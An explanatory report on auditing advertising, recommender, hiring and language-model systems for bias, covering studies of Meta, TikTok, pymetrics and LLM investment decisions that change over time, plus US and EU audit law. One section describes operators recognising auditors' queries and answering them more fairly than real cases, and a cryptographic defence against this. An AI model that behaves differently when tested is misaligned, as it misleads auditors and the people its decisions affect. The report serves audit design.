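Outsiders can audit an advertising platform by buying two similar advertisements and comparing who sees them, since they can't ask the platform for its decision about a particular person. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) did this with college advertisements on Meta in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. Each pair advertised one for-profit and one public college, both with online courses and fairly open admission. Black students make up 25 per cent of enrolment at for-profit colleges in the United States and 14 per cent at public ones, and the researchers suspected that Meta's algorithms had learned this pattern. They ran both advertisements for the same audience at the same time, so that rival advertisers and the mix of people online would affect both equally.

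Meta showed ads for the for-profit colleges to relatively more Black users, and the difference was statistically significant in two of three pairs. The difference grew when the researchers used the kind of images the colleges themselves use. The Variance Reduction System did not cover education.

The researchers could see only totals by region, from which they inferred race. They could not see the relevance scores behind each delivery, so they could not separate a response to race from, say, greater familiarity with one college's brand. The design also measures only the difference between two advertisements, so it would not have detected any steering towards white users if Meta had steered both to the same extent.

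### Test accounts

Auditors can study a recommender by creating accounts with different characteristics or habits and recording what the platform shows them. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) used this method to repeat experiments from more than three years earlier. In 16 of their 17 set-ups, they ran a control account alongside one that differed in a single respect, such as its location or how long it watched certain videos. In the remaining set-up, the two accounts behaved identically, to show how much feeds vary by chance. The researchers planned for each account to scroll through 250 videos in each of four sessions.

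The earlier studies had found that following a creator changed recommendations the most, but in 2025 watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. Recommendations had also become more varied. Two accounts that behaved identically saw feeds that were about 10 per cent similar by hashtag, compared with 35 per cent in one of the original studies. None of these experiments measured a gap between groups. To show that a platform treats women and men differently, an auditor would need many accounts, because even two identical accounts see mostly different videos.

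Platforms can also treat test accounts differently from people's accounts. TikTok banned five test accounts during the study and 15 more afterwards. When Mosnar and colleagues requested TikTok's data on their accounts, most of the likes and follows were missing, so the recommender may never have used them. The same happened to ordinary accounts that used only the website, so TikTok had not necessarily singled out the test accounts. Repeating the two original studies took about nine person-months, partly because one had published incomplete code and the other's code was no longer available.

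### Totals and records from the operator

An operator can measure things that outsiders can't, and may agree to run an auditor's tests and return the totals, as Amsterdam did. The case of the hiring company pymetrics shows how much information such totals can leave out.

Applicants to pymetrics's clients played online games, and a model trained for each job recommended some of the applicants. The company tested every model against a fairness constraint, the four-fifths rule. Under this US guideline, regulators may investigate if a group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most-selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Pymetrics ran the test on a set of past players whose race and sex were known, and retrained or abandoned any model that failed.

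In 2020, pymetrics gave outside researchers its source code. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues confirmed in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and that every path through it led to the fairness test. They also tried and failed to trick it into approving a biased model by feeding it malicious data. Pymetrics' own researchers later published selection rates across all its clients, and no group's rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's.

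Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, then obtained records of 4.2 million real applications from 2018 to 2022. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did this and found that the ratio for Black applicants was below four-fifths in about 82 of 772 positions, after correcting for the number of tests. Those positions received more than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

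Bana gives a simplified example of the cause in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). Suppose the models recommend 70 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. They recommend 120 of 200 people in each group overall, but for finance jobs the Black rate is only 71 per cent of the white rate.

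The pymetrics records are rare evidence of how models trained under a fairness constraint perform in real use. The constraint seems to have held on the past players but not always among applicants. Some of the 82 positions may be false alarms, because the significance test checks only whether two rates differ at all, and a position with a true ratio of 0.85 could measure 0.79 by chance. The researchers also counted every score above 0.5 as a recommendation, whereas pymetrics tested models at the level each client planned to use, so a model could pass at a stricter level and fail at 0.5. On the other hand, only 40 per cent of applicants reported their race, which left many positions with too few people to test.

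Direct access has limits too. Bommasani and colleagues did not know which applicants would have done the job well, so they couldn't calculate equal opportunity, and they did not see whom the employers finally hired. They also relied on the vendor's willingness to share, and they worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing.

### When the operator knows about the test

An operator that can recognise an auditor's queries can give them fairer decisions than its customers get. To do this, it may only need to guess each person's group and approve a few more people from the disadvantaged group.

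*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a defence in which the operator labels a large set of cases and a cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve some of the answers without revealing which. If approval rates differed by ten points between two groups of equal size, an operator that knew the auditor's 1,000 cases could hide the gap by changing 50 answers. If those cases were hidden among 100,000, it would have to change about 5,000, leaving far more changed answers that someone could later compare with real decisions. That comparison is still necessary because an operator could use a fairer model for the entire audit than it uses for real decisions.

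Code review has a similar weakness, since the reviewed code may not be the code that later runs. Wilson and colleagues kept their methods secret from pymetrics until the audit began, which made it harder for the company to prepare for particular tests. Records of past decisions are probably the hardest evidence to falsify, because the people they describe know how the system treated them.

### Repeating an audit after a year

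Even an honest audit result can stop being true over time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested this with an invented venture-capital fund. A language model read a startup's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The names indicated sex and one of six origins, and the university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology).

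In each run, a model judged each of 216 founders 25 times, for a total of 5,400 queries. Facchini ran four models in September 2025, six in September 2026, and six on each of six different pitches in October 2026, for 248,400 queries over 13 months. The 2026 models came from five providers.

Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1 could still be accessed the same way a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and DeepSeek's had disappeared from the hosting service that Facchini used. The table shows how much more money, on average, each model gave founders from elite universities, counting a refusal as zero.

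| Provider | 2025 model | What happened to it | Elite premium, 2025 model (euros) | Elite premium, successor in 2026 (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1 | Shutdown planned for January 2027 | 16,950 | 24,987 |
| Google | gemini-2.0-flash | Shut down in June 2026 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Host withdrew it in May 2026 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | mistral-large-2411 | Retired in May 2026 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

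Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1, which had no counterpart in 2025, gave elite founders 36,709 euros more. The premium was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch. In October, it was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions involved OpenAI's newer model.

The surviving model, gpt-4.1, changed while keeping the same name. Facchini sent the same prompts as before, but the elite premium had fallen to 12,966 euros and an advantage for French names had disappeared. A joint test of nine effects found a change that chance would produce about once in 200 times. No single change passed the strictest test, which allows for the small number of names and for testing nine effects.

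An auditor who compared only the amounts invested would have reported an improvement in DeepSeek's successor and missed a growing bias in who got funded. Among funded founders, the elite premium fell from 30,435 to 9,403 euros, but the gap in the chance of getting any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points.

Providers decide when these changes happen. OpenAI and Mistral both state that they give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but both gave three months' notice for the models in this study. Google states no minimum notice period for its stable models. On 8 October 2026, it began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash, which was eight weeks old, to gemini-3.8-flash, and announced this only in a changelog. None of the contracts that Facchini read guarantees a stable model.

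### Whether the bias outlasts the evidence

Facchini concludes that a whole class of models can share a bias because providers train them on similar data, but that an audit result applies only to one model on one date. When the provider replaces the model, a shared bias persists, but the old audit does not show that the new model has it. An organisation that hosts its own copy of a model avoids this problem because it decides when the model changes.

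The study supports the claim about evidence better than the claim about bias. An audit of a retired model can't show how its successor behaves, and the successors did differ from the originals. The change in gpt-4.1 is less certain. Facchini repeated each model's run only once, after five weeks, so the normal variation between runs is unknown. In those five weeks, the elite premium of claude-fable-5-1 rose by 34,421 euros, though its name stayed the same. If models can change that much in a few weeks, the fall of about 4,000 euros in gpt-4.1's premium over a year may have been ordinary fluctuation. This would not reassure a regulator, because an audit could then become inaccurate within weeks.

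The claim that bias persists is based on a case that favours it. Facchini chose the elite premium partly because it had to be large and present in all the models. He developed the theory after collecting the data from the first two dates. University prestige is not a protected attribute, and a fund may have reasons to reward it, so developers have had little reason to remove the preference. None of the models is known to have been trained under a constraint against it.

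The results for race are different. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. Older models favoured white-sounding names, later ones favoured Black-sounding names, and the most recent moved towards neutrality. The paper suggests that the reversal came from successive rounds of alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. An auditor who relied on findings from the older models would have been wrong about the direction of bias in the later ones.

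Some biases are shared across models at a given time. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations and found demographic effects in every model family. The models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates. In Facchini's study, every run on the original pitch favoured female founders. A preference probably lasts longest when developers do not try to change it. Facchini recommends auditing a class of models instead of a single one, but a class-wide audit for race or sex bias may need repeating as often as any other audit.

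### What the law requires in December 2026

| Law | Main duty | Timing | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Independent bias audit of automated hiring tools | Within a year of use | Yes |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Monitoring after release, control of feedback loops, and a new assessment after major unplanned changes | Throughout the system's life | Not yet |
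| EU Digital Services Act | Independent audit of very large platforms, and data for approved researchers | Yearly audit, data on request | Yes |

Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within a year of its use, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The law does not limit how large a disparity between groups the audit may find. Bommasani and colleagues say the city's guidance appears to let a vendor pool data from many employers, the kind of pooling that hid the failures at pymetrics.

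Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if a tool is the main factor in a decision or can override other factors, and outsiders can rarely check whether that is the case. An employer that has published no audit may therefore be breaking the law or may not be covered by it.

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according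 to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Illinois has taken a different approach since January 2026, prohibiting discriminatory uses of AI in employment and requiring employers to give notice of AI use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

The EU AI Act deals more directly with change over time. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and to address any feedback loop that remains. It sets no numerical limit on the fairness gap that such a loop may open.

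Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. But if a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A bank could therefore describe its quarterly recalibration in advance and carry it out without a new assessment, which saves a great deal of repeated work. This exemption would be safer if the plan also stated how far the gap between groups may move before a new assessment is required.

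Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) report in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that the EU has since postponed them while it completes standards and guidance. The European Commission originally proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Facchini finds no rule in the Act that would require the provider of a general-purpose model to give notice before changing it, even once the postponed rules apply. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a model would have to monitor a system that another company can replace.

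Most recommenders fall outside the high-risk list, but the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These audits check whether a platform meets its legal duties, such as explaining its recommender and offering a version that does not use personal profiles. They don't have to measure gaps between groups.

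The published audits are often superficial. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. YouTube's auditors said they had compared recommendations before and after changing a user's settings. The Facebook and Instagram reports were almost identical in method and conclusions, although the platforms differ, and they overlooked how people experience the controls. Outside researchers could check such reports with test accounts, as *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) suggests. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, including discrimination. No similar right exists for hiring algorithms in the United States, where Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider one.

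### When to repeat an audit

Yearly audits are easy to schedule and enforce, but they miss changes made between audits. Suppose an employer audited a hiring tool built on gemini-3.7-flash when Google released the model in August 2026. Under a yearly rule, the employer could rely on the result until August 2027, even though requests to gemini-3.7-flash have gone to a different model since October.

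Facchini would instead trigger a new audit when the provider announces a retirement or a redirect, or when the technical label that identifies the model changes. This rule would have caught Google's redirect but missed the jump in claude-fable-5-1, whose label stayed the same. It would also miss a change in the applicants, which can open a gap even when the model doesn't change.

The two approaches work better together. An operator could run a short standard test after every announced change and at regular intervals, and commission a full audit of real decisions once a year. Sequential tests suit the frequent checks because repeated testing does not add false alarms. The short test can be quick. One of Facchini's 5,400-query runs took 66 minutes. But a run of that size can reliably detect only fairly large changes. For founders' origins, the smallest detectable change was about a sixth of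 the standard deviation in the amounts invested.

Repeated audits are useful only if their results are comparable. Ceross and Zhu want each report to state which versions and periods it covers, how the auditor sampled cases and obtained outcomes, and how many people from each group it included. They also recommend keeping a frozen copy of the old model. A customer can't do this if the provider withdraws the model, so providers would have to keep retired versions available to auditors for a time.

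### Who should pay

Operators usually pay for audits of their own systems, as Meta did under its settlement. This gives the auditor a reason to please the client. The pymetrics audit reduced that pressure because the company paid in full in advance as a university grant, whatever the result, and the researchers kept the right to publish. Even so, pymetrics agreed only to an audit of its code and one fairness claim. The failures appeared only when other researchers examined live decisions.

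When a system is built on another company's model, each company could pay to audit the part it controls. The provider would pay to repeat a standard test whenever it changed the model, since only the provider knows when that happens and one test could serve many customers. The employer or bank using the system would pay to audit its own decisions, because the provider does not see its applicants. Facchini divides responsibility in much the same way.

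US courts are still deciding how to divide legal liability. Dunham reports that in a case against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, a federal judge ruled that the supplier can count as an employer under anti-discrimination law. But Bana thinks the legal risk lies mainly with the hiring company.

Operators should not choose their auditors alone, no matter who pays. A regulator could collect a fee from operators and assign the auditors itself, so that operators could not switch to a more lenient one the next year. The regulator would still need access to decision records and change logs. Ragnedda and Ruiu want public bodies to write that access, and the right to independent testing, into their contracts before they buy a system.
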